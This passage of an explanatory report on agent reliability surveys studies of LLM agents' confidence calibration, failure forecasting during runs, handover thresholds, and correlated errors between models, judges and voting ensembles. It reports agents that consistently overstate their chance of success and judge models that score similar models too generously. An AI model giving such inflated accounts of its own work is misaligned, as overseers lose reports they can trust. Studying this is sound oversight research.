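| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Nearly every estimate was much too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

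Confidence estimates fell as the work went on, but mostly by the same amount whether or not the task would succeed. Claude's confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have been as likely to stop a run that would succeed as one that would fail.

The estimates made before the task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the agent had less information. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models show the same pattern, but it is safer to conclude that reading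 a finished patch gave no clear advantage.

Predicting the average success rate every time would have earned a better Brier score than any of these estimates. If the reviewer had given 35%, GPT's average, for every GPT patch, its score would have been 0.23 (lower is better). The actual scores were 0.33 before the task, 0.40 after it and 0.31 when the reviewer looked for bugs. Predicting the average would also have scored better for the other two models.

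Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated on GAIA, but here it gave an average estimate of 61% for patches that succeeded 27% of the time. Both the tasks and the method of asking for estimates were different, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Either way, an airline could not assume that a model with a low calibration error on web research would be equally well calibrated on refunds.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also had models estimate their chance of success before an attempt and, on software tasks, after each tool call. It too found overconfidence in every model, as Kaddour and colleagues note. The study also examined how models decide whether to attempt a task when failure is costly, where an inflated estimate leads an agent to take on work it should refuse.

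### Why agents overstate their chances

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer relies too heavily on how plausible a patch looks and stops accounting for how hard the task was. In one task, on a web browser's dark-mode setting, the estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, because the agent did not have the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave it 82%, but it failed. Looking for bugs can counteract this. In another task where the patch failed, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change 85%, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that a later part of the program would drop the new field.

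Anchoring cannot be the main source of overconfidence, because the estimates were already far too high before any patch existed. Seeing the patch lowered the average estimate for Gemini and Claude and raised it only slightly for GPT. Anchoring may still explain why the reviews were so poor at separating good patches from bad ones.

Models might also favour their own work. To test this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT's confidence averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, averaging 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can add to overconfidence in some models but does not account for it.

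A general tendency to give high numbers fits these results better. Gemini's average of 99% before the task left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. When the prompt told GPT to look for bugs, its estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the new wording mostly lowered the numbers without adding information. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's calibration error much further, from 0.42 to 0.01, with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success. This removes overconfidence but cannot make the estimates better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. If the original estimates carry little information, the corrected ones will all be close to the average success rate, like agent C's.

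For Gemini and Claude, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that the search produced some real information. The difference was not statistically significant for either model. Across the study, this kind of review cost $0.52 a task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

The tendency may come from training. According to Princeton's *Insights* page, OpenAI argues that models keep making things up because evaluations reward guessing. If a test gives no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank one, guessing is worthwhile even when the chance of being right is small. This explains why models give answers they have no good basis for more directly than it explains why they report high confidence when asked. Rabanser and colleagues see the improvement in calibration as a sign that developers now train for it, but they did not vary the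 training, so their study cannot test the idea.

Agents also lack information. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, agents estimated a patch's chance of success by reading the code, while tests determined whether it succeeded. Lin and colleagues point out that a model cannot estimate the uncertainty that comes from its tools and surroundings by examining itself. Missing information is a good explanation for weak discrimination but a poor one for overconfidence, since an agent with little information should give a figure near its usual success rate.

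Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from faulty benchmarks. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and gives high confidence will look overconfident. In an earlier edition of Princeton's dashboard, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, the model at its highest reasoning setting, had a calibration error of 0.32 on the original τ-bench airline tasks and 0.19 on the 26 verified tasks. Its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The tasks researchers removed may also have been harder, so the answer keys need not account for the whole difference.

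Finally, an agent that starts every task afresh has no record of its past failures. Barkan and colleagues tested whether such a record helps by showing models their own successes and failures as they worked. Many models didn't learn from it, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and made substantially better decisions about which tasks to take on.

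## Can failure be predicted while a task is still running?

A warning that a refund is probably wrong is little use after the agent has paid it. A confidence score at every step would let the airline decide before payment whether to let the agent continue, stop it, or hand the case to a member of staff.

### When to hand over a case

Suppose a wrong refund costs the airline $100 and handing a case to staff costs $10, including their time and occasional mistakes. If the agent's chance of success is r, letting it continue costs an average of 100 × (1 − r) dollars. This is more than $10 when r is below 90%, so the airline should hand over those cases. The rule depends on the agent's stated confidence being calibrated. If the agent succeeds only 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, each case it keeps at that confidence costs $30 on average.

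Selective execution means letting an agent act only when its confidence is above a threshold. Suppose an agent receives ten requests. If it attempted them all, it would succeed where its stated confidence was 95%, 90%, 85%, 75%, 70% and 50%, and fail where it was 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%.

| Minimum confidence | Requests attempted | Failures | Error rate | Total cost at $10 a handover | Total cost at $60 a handover |
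|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 0 | 0% | $70 | $420 |
| 70% | 6 | 1 | 17% | $140 | $340 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 25% | $220 | $320 |
| None | 10 | 4 | 40% | $400 | $400 |

Plotting the error rate against the share of tasks attempted gives a risk–coverage curve. Here the error rate rises from 0% to 40% as the agent attempts more requests. If confidence were unrelated to success, the error rate would stay at about 40% however few requests the agent attempted. The best point on the curve depends on the cost of a handover. If a handover costs $10, the airline should let the agent attempt only three requests, and if it costs $60, eight.

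Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to interrupt an agent partway through a task should rest on "intervention advantage", the expected result of stepping in minus the expected result of letting the run continue. The chance of failure alone is not enough, because stepping in can help much more in one run than in another with the same chance. Suppose an airline's agent is handling two refunds, each with a 40% chance of going wrong. In the first, the agent may have opened the wrong booking, and a question to the customer would settle it. In the second, it may already have sent the money to the wrong account, so a handover would cost $10 and probably recover nothing. Waiting a few more steps would give the airline more evidence, but the agent might do something irreversible in the meantime.

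### Why confidence in each step is not enough

At each step, an agent can state its confidence that the step will do its job, or its confidence that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for the two:

- **Step-level calibration:** Pr(Y(t) = 1 | c(t) = p) = p. Here c(t) is the confidence in step t, and Y(t) is 1 if the step achieves its own goal. Of the steps given 98%, 98% succeed.
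- **Trajectory-level calibration:** Pr(Y = 1 | R(t) = r) = r for every t. Here R(t) is the forecast after step t, and Y is 1 if the whole task succeeds. This has to hold at each step number separately, counting only the runs that get that far.

The handover rule needs a forecast for the whole task. The obvious way to get one is to multiply the step confidences. For twenty steps at 98% confidence each, this gives 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

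That figure is right if the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task. Agents can often recover, though, by repeating a failed search or correcting a wrong entry. If an agent repairs half its mistakes, each step has a 1% chance of doing lasting damage, and the task succeeds 82% of the time.

Multiplying the confidence in each step can overestimate or underestimate the task's chance of success when mistakes are linked. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is calibrated for both, and the product is 25%. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

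In a twenty-step task, perfectly calibrated step confidences of 98% are compatible with any task success rate from 60% to 98%, even if a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Suppose 2% of requests contain an unusual fare code that makes the agent get every step wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. Each step and the whole task then succeed 98% of the time. If instead no run contains more than one mistake, the 2% failure rates of the twenty steps add up, and 40% of runs fail.

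A step can also achieve its own goal but make a later one impossible, as when the τ-bench agent exchanged one item and then could not exchange the other. Lin and colleagues point out that researchers could avoid this problem by counting such a step as a failure. But they would then have to know whether the task could still succeed, which is what the forecast is meant to estimate.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of correlated mistakes in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. A planning program supplied with the benchmark calculates how many moves remain to the goal, and they counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number. Multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps gave a 49% chance of getting through them without a mistake. The actual figure was 62%, because runs that had gone well so far tended to keep going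 well.

Overconfidence can distort a prediction of whole-task success more than linked mistakes do. If an agent states 98% confidence at each of twenty steps, multiplying those figures predicts a 67% chance that every step succeeds. If its real success rate is 95% per step and the steps are independent, the chance is only 36%. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one set-up where mistakes were measurably linked, overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the link.

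### Asking for a forecast at every step

The agent can instead forecast the final result directly. Lin and colleagues asked for a forecast at every step and compared each one with how the run ended. They call the calibration error over all forecasts the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE).

Pooling forecasts from different steps can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success, and 75% of runs at step one go on to succeed, compared with 45% of an equal number at step six. The average success rate is 60%, so the pooled error is zero, although the forecast is 15 points too low at step one and 15 points too high at step six. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap between forecast and success rate at each step. They also compare the agent with a simple baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.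 The baseline can't use the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends.

Two models attempted 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, with a limit of six steps per question. Two other models attempted ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The gaps below are in percentage points, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
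|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models became much more overconfident late in a run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Part of the reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 will fail. An agent that kept its forecast steady would therefore become overconfident, and these agents did not lower theirs enough as runs went on.

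On ALFWorld, the step number predicted failure far better than the agent's own forecast. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen's runs and 0.77 for Llama's, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the forecasts. Llama was more confident in steps from runs that failed than in steps from runs that succeeded. On HotpotQA, where most runs had about three steps, the step number was of little use. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, but they were much worse calibrated. An airline should therefore check whether a confidence figure is more informative than a simple alarm for runs that are taking too long.

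Fitting a correction to the pooled forecasts did not solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the correction cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, it reduced the error to almost zero by making all the forecasts nearly the same, like agent C's.

A useful warning would also have to come early. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' average confidence in the mistaken action was about 85%. The agent later recovered in roughly 60% of these runs, but no more than 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps the agent used to undo the mistake.

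### Learning from the whole trajectory

Instead of asking for a forecast, the airline could look for signs of trouble in how the model produced its output. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe a method for this called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It works in three stages:

1. Record the probabilities the model gave to its tokens at every step of a run.
2. Summarise them in 48 numbers. Nineteen describe how confidence changes, such as its largest drop between steps. Fourteen cover the first and last steps, ten measure how unstable the probabilities are within steps, and five describe the run's length and how its tokens are spread over the steps.
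3. Combine the numbers into a chance of success, using weights learned from past runs.

The last stage is a logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)))

The x's are the 48 numbers. The fitting program adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that confidence is high for past runs that succeeded and low for those that failed. It also penalises large weights, because a formula fitted to a few hundred runs could otherwise work only on those runs. One version of the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and it kept an average of 5 to 23 of the 48 numbers, depending on the benchmark.

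Zhang and colleagues tested the method with six models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on eight benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, science and web research. They used up to 500 tasks from each benchmark. The table compares three methods on three of the benchmarks. The corrected last-step figure is the average token probability in the final step, adjusted with one parameter fitted to past results.

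| Benchmark | Measure | Agent's stated confidence | Corrected last step | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | Calibration error | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Calibration error | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | Calibration error | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

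On SimpleQA and GPQA, most of the improvement in calibration came from learning from past results, since the simple correction achieved nearly as much. Using the whole trajectory mainly helped to rank runs. On HLE, calibration improved greatly but the ranking hardly changed, so the method mostly learned to give low confidence scores on a benchmark where agents usually fail. The calibration error of 0.03 is also smaller than the error in the grades, which came from another model that agreed with human experts only 90–95% of the time.

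Combining all runs from seven benchmarks gave an AUROC of 0.84, higher than on any single benchmark. Some of that probably comes from detecting which benchmark a run belongs to, because runs on easy benchmarks succeed more often.

A formula fitted to one kind of task sometimes worked on another. One fitted to SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA as a formula fitted to HotpotQA. On GPQA, however, its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a formula fitted to GPQA. A formula fitted to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, ranked HLE runs as well as one fitted to HLE, but its calibration error was 0.50. Because the probabilities can be wrong on a new kind of task even when the ranking is still good, an airline that used the formula for a new kind of request would have to reset its handover threshold.

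Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general formula to seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which was not one of them. It was better calibrated than a formula fitted to GAIA's own 165 tasks (calibration error of 0.12 against 0.14) but worse at separating successes from failures (AUROC of 0.65 against 0.69). Its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% for every task.

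These results come from finished runs, and some of the 48 numbers, such as those describing the last step, are fully meaningful only after a run ends. Zhang and colleagues propose applying the same approach to unfinished runs. For now, the method is better suited to deciding whether a person should check a result before the airline acts on it. It requires a model whose provider reveals token probabilities.

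### Training the agent to forecast the outcome

Developers who can retrain the model can also teach it to predict its own failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara rewarded an agent for forecasts that matched the final result. Earlier training methods had mostly rewarded confidence that matched the correctness of the current step or answer.

The training uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. Every attempt ends in success or failure, and that result becomes the label Y for all its steps, so nobody has to grade each step. The reward for a forecast c is 1 − (c − Y)², which is 1 minus the Brier score.

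Suppose two of six attempts at a task succeed. A forecast of 80% scores 0.96 in each success and 0.36 in each failure, or 0.56 on average. A forecast of 33% scores 0.78 on average, the highest possible if the forecast is the same in all six attempts. To do better, the agent would have to detect what distinguishes the two successes from the four failures.

Hathidara first trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded runs from three simulated environments: ALFWorld, the text game TextWorld and the online shop WebShop. The AUROC of its forecasts of whether a run would succeed rose from between 0.46 and 0.58, which is near chance, to between 0.68 and 0.85. The tenth of steps with the most confident forecasts came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step. On WebShop, six different reward formulas gave similar results, so the choice of formula seemed to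 matter less than rewarding the forecast at all.

As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, much of the trained forecasts' performance could come from knowing how far along a run was. Step number and output length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on ALFWorld and 0.86 on TextWorld, better than the trained forecasts. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two measures, the trained forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's forecasts were near 0.5. Training had therefore added some information beyond step number and output length.

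Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent's average forecast of its chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, so most of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

Selective execution gives better evidence that the forecasts became more informative. Among the most confident tenth of forecasts from the first three steps, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's overall success rate stayed at about 20%. Rewarding only the correct format for stating confidence did not produce a similar gain.

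The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training had not detectably improved the agent's ability to tell them apart. Knowing which tasks will fail would help an airline using agent A, but an airline using agent B would need warnings about particular attempts. On TextWorld, the trained agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first three steps, but Hathidara could not establish that the forecast reward caused the improvement.

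### Stronger agents and longer tasks

None of these three studies tested a leading model on a long task. Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 2.7 steps per question, and the 50-step runs used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Fifty simple moves in a simulated house are also very different from work that would take a person an hour or more. Hathidara also tested a 14-billion-parameter model, but its AUROC improved by only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

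The closest evidence on stronger agents comes from the software experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, in which a drop in confidence was a poor predictor of whether a run would fail. They measured confidence at fixed fractions of each run, which a live monitor could not do because it would not know how many steps remained.

Predicting failure in long tasks also requires a lot of data. If each step has a 2% chance of a mistake, only about 18 of 1,000 runs will reach step 200 without one, which leaves very few for estimating what happens next. Lin and colleagues found no public collection of agent runs from several fields for comparing forecasting methods under the same rules.

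A monitor that stops runs is also harder to test, because nobody can see whether the stopped runs would have succeeded. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off the interventions while testing the forecasts, or correcting for the missing runs. Testing the handovers would mean measuring how cases turn out after staff take over, including the time staff spend working out what the agent has already done.

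## What does agreement between different models show?

An airline could have a second model decide each refund request separately and compare its decision with the agent's. New requests have no answer key, so a match would be a useful sign that the decision is right. But if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, they will also agree on wrong decisions, and the comparison will catch few of the agent's errors.

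Suppose each request should be either approved or denied, and each model decides correctly 80% of the time. The value of a match depends on how often both are wrong about the same request:

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Chance that a matching decision is right | 94% | 86% | 80% |

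Models that share more errors agree more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence that their decision is right. If their errors are identical, a decision they agree on is no more likely to be right than one model's decision alone.

A match is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are more possible wrong answers. If there were four possible refund amounts and each wrong amount was equally likely, independent models would choose the same wrong amount on only 1.3% of requests, and 98% of matches would be right.

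### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two models give the same answer. Some researchers use a pass-or-fail version, which counts the items that both models get right or both get wrong. Two accurate models will score highly on either version even if their errors are independent, because both usually give the right answer. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, the pass-or-fail agreement expected by chance is

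expected = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)

For two models with 90% accuracy, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. For two models with 50% accuracy, it is 50%. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this figure, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 0 when the models' errors are independent and 1 when their outcomes are identical. In the middle column of the table, the models agree on 84% of requests and would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa is 0.5.

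This version of kappa counts two different wrong answers as agreement, since both models failed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure for multiple-choice questions that avoids this. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), and it uses the probability each model gives to every option:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that answers drawn from the two models would match. Average it over all questions to get the observed agreement.
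2. Find the average probability each model gives to the correct option, m₁ and m₂. With k options per question, the expected agreement is m₁m₂ + (1−m₁)(1−m₂)/(k−1), which assumes that independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options.
3. Put both figures into the kappa formula.

If two models each assign the correct option a probability of 80% on average and there are four options, the expected agreement is 65%. An observed agreement of 75% would give a CAPA of 0.28. When a provider does not reveal probabilities, researchers can assign the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0.

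### Choosing the same wrong answer

A simpler way to keep accuracy from inflating agreement is to look only at the questions both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this with results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it compares 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

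Kim and colleagues used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 7 points, having the same base architecture added 8, and higher accuracy in both models added 5.

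An airline therefore can't assume that buying its second model from another company will make the two models' errors independent. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and calculated each error by subtracting the human rating from the model's rating. For pairs of models from different companies, the errors had an average correlation of about 0.65. This correlation is harder to interpret because the ratings are a matter of opinion. If the models shared a reasonable view that the human rater did not, it would count as a shared error.

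Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher among the more accurate models. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers do not think difficulty explains the trend. Wrong answer keys could explain part of it. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two models that answer all of those correctly will appear to make the same mistakes, and these false errors will be a larger share of the recorded errors for more accurate models.

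### Tempting wrong answers

Using random guessing as the baseline for agreement also has a weakness. Some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, so two models with little else in common might both choose the same one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the other models in their study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks.

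Each model answered every question five times, so each question gives 25 ways to pair an answer from one model with an answer from another. Suppose the first model is right twice and gives the wrong answer B three times, while the second is right once, answers B twice and gives another wrong answer, C, twice. Both are right in 2 of the 25 pairings. Both answer B in 6 of the other 23, so the rate of correlated wrong answers is 6/23, or 26%.

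The rate expected by chance is

expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong answers from the two models, and h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. In the example, p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.8. If h is 0.5, the expected rate is also 26% and kappa is 0. If h is 0.25, the expected rate is 13% and kappa is 0.15. Tieman and Markou made this calculation over whole benchmarks.

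Kappa averaged about 0.14 across pairs, so models still chose the same wrong answers more often than this stricter baseline predicts. Kappa barely changed with how similar in meaning the models' ordinary writing was. Tieman and Markou found that a better predictor was how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' responses together, adjusted for the characters each model uses. Average kappa fell from 0.17 in the most similar band of pairs to 0.09 in the least similar. They have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate and have not yet applied the measure to agents.

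The baseline is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether two models are more alike than models in general. An airline would also need the uncorrected rate, because a trick request that causes every model to fail does the airline as much harm as one that causes only those two to fail.

### When one model judges another

Shared errors also affect grading. When there is no answer key, developers often ask one model to judge whether another's answers are right. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges saw the written answers but not the key. The researchers measured the models' real accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time, but that model's real accuracy was 41%. It judged Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time,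 when the real accuracy was 51%.

Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's CAPA similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They did not vary similarity while keeping ability fixed, so the experiment does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

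Kim and colleagues marked an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge model's own. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. An airline that uses a model to grade its agent's refunds should therefore check a sample by hand before relying on the scores.

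### How much does voting help?

If three models with 80% accuracy make independent errors, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Now suppose that 10% of requests contain a trap that fools every model. To keep its overall accuracy at 80%, each model must be right on 88.9% of the rest. If errors on those are independent, the vote is right 87% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise it above 90%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent models were each right on only 40% of approve-or-deny decisions, the majority would be right on 35%.

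For numerical estimates, a group can take an average instead of a vote. If n estimates have errors of equal variance and every pair has correlation r, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured r on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of meals an airline serves in a year. Fifteen open models answered 529 such questions about 2.5 million times. The paper measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out.

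Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty of them are therefore worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent answers, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69. Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty are worth 1.10.

These correlations describe errors across all the questions. On any one question, a model's answers scattered independently around the same wrong value. Averaging removed the scatter but did not correct that value. Teams of thirty copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had been centred on the correct value.

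Mixing models helped somewhat more. Mixed teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixed teams tested was significantly better than the best single-model team. The models were small, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and answered from memory. Stronger models that can look things up might share fewer errors.

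Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see each other's answers and revise them. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the team's shared error had barely changed. Agreement reached after discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate answers. An airline that wanted to use agreement as a check would need to hide the first model's decision from the second.

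Retrieving evidence can also lead agents to make the same errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three agents that decided how bets on real events should be settled. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. In one design, discussion between the agents made the results worse.

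### Do different agents fail the same tasks?

There is less evidence on agents than on single answers, and most of it comes from software. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All 19 agents failed on 55 of the tasks, and all 19 solved another 29. If each agent had succeeded independently at its own average rate, both groups would almost certainly have been empty.

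Mehtiyev and Assunção report the share of tasks on which two agents had the same outcome. For agents with the same model and different scaffolds, it was 71% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85–88% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. For agents with the same scaffold and different models, it ranged from 47% to 88%. They conclude that which tasks an agent solves depends more on the model than on the scaffold.

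Raw agreement makes this contrast look larger than it is. On the scaffold SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1%, so they could not have had the same outcome on more than 48.5%. The published success rates make it possible to calculate kappa for some pairs:

| Pair of agents | Same outcome | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two scaffolds | 71% | 49% | 0.43 |
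| Claude Opus 4.5 on two scaffolds | 93% | 67% | 0.79 |
| Most similar pair of different models on the scaffold OpenHands | 88% | 62% at most | 0.68 at least |

The two Opus agents have the highest kappa in the table, but a pair of different models can come close. The success rates also imply that one Opus agent failed about 85% of the tasks the other failed. Each agent attempted each task only once, so chance variation between runs probably lowers all these figures.

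Twelve of the 55 tasks that no agent solved looked easy, because they needed changes to only one file and no more than ten lines. The best agents found the right file every time. In ten cases, Mehtiyev and Assunção traced the failure to poor judgement about where or how widely to make the fix. In one, a plotting program doubled an image's resolution every time a user saved and reopened it. The correct fix stored the original value, but the agent tried to stop the doubling in four other files. As with τ-bench, some of the unsolved tasks may be faulty.

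The same pattern appears in *DeployBench* (2026), where agents had to install and run software from research papers. All five models failed the same 19 tasks, and another 31 tasks had mixed results. If each model made one attempt per task, those 19 tasks account for 95 of the 181 failed runs.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) varied the models experimentally instead of comparing existing agents. In 18,000 missions, one agent handed work to another, and a program checked whether each agent followed fixed rules. When both agents used the same small model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from another company had no detectable further effect.

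The 90% figure depends on how often agents fail. Two independent agents that each fail 10% of the time would both fail in 5% of the missions where either does, but if each failed 90% of the time, that share would be 82%. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that such measures can make the less closely linked of two pairs look more closely linked, so they also report an odds ratio, which does not have this problem. The odds of one agent failing were about 780 times as high when the other had failed. Some of that link may come from the handover, since a bad result from one agent can make the next one fail.

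### Voting between coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether voting still helps when agents share mistakes. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-interception program and often failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, coding agents using 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a short test, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs.

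On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometry error. They drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle. This error appeared across different agents and all three languages.

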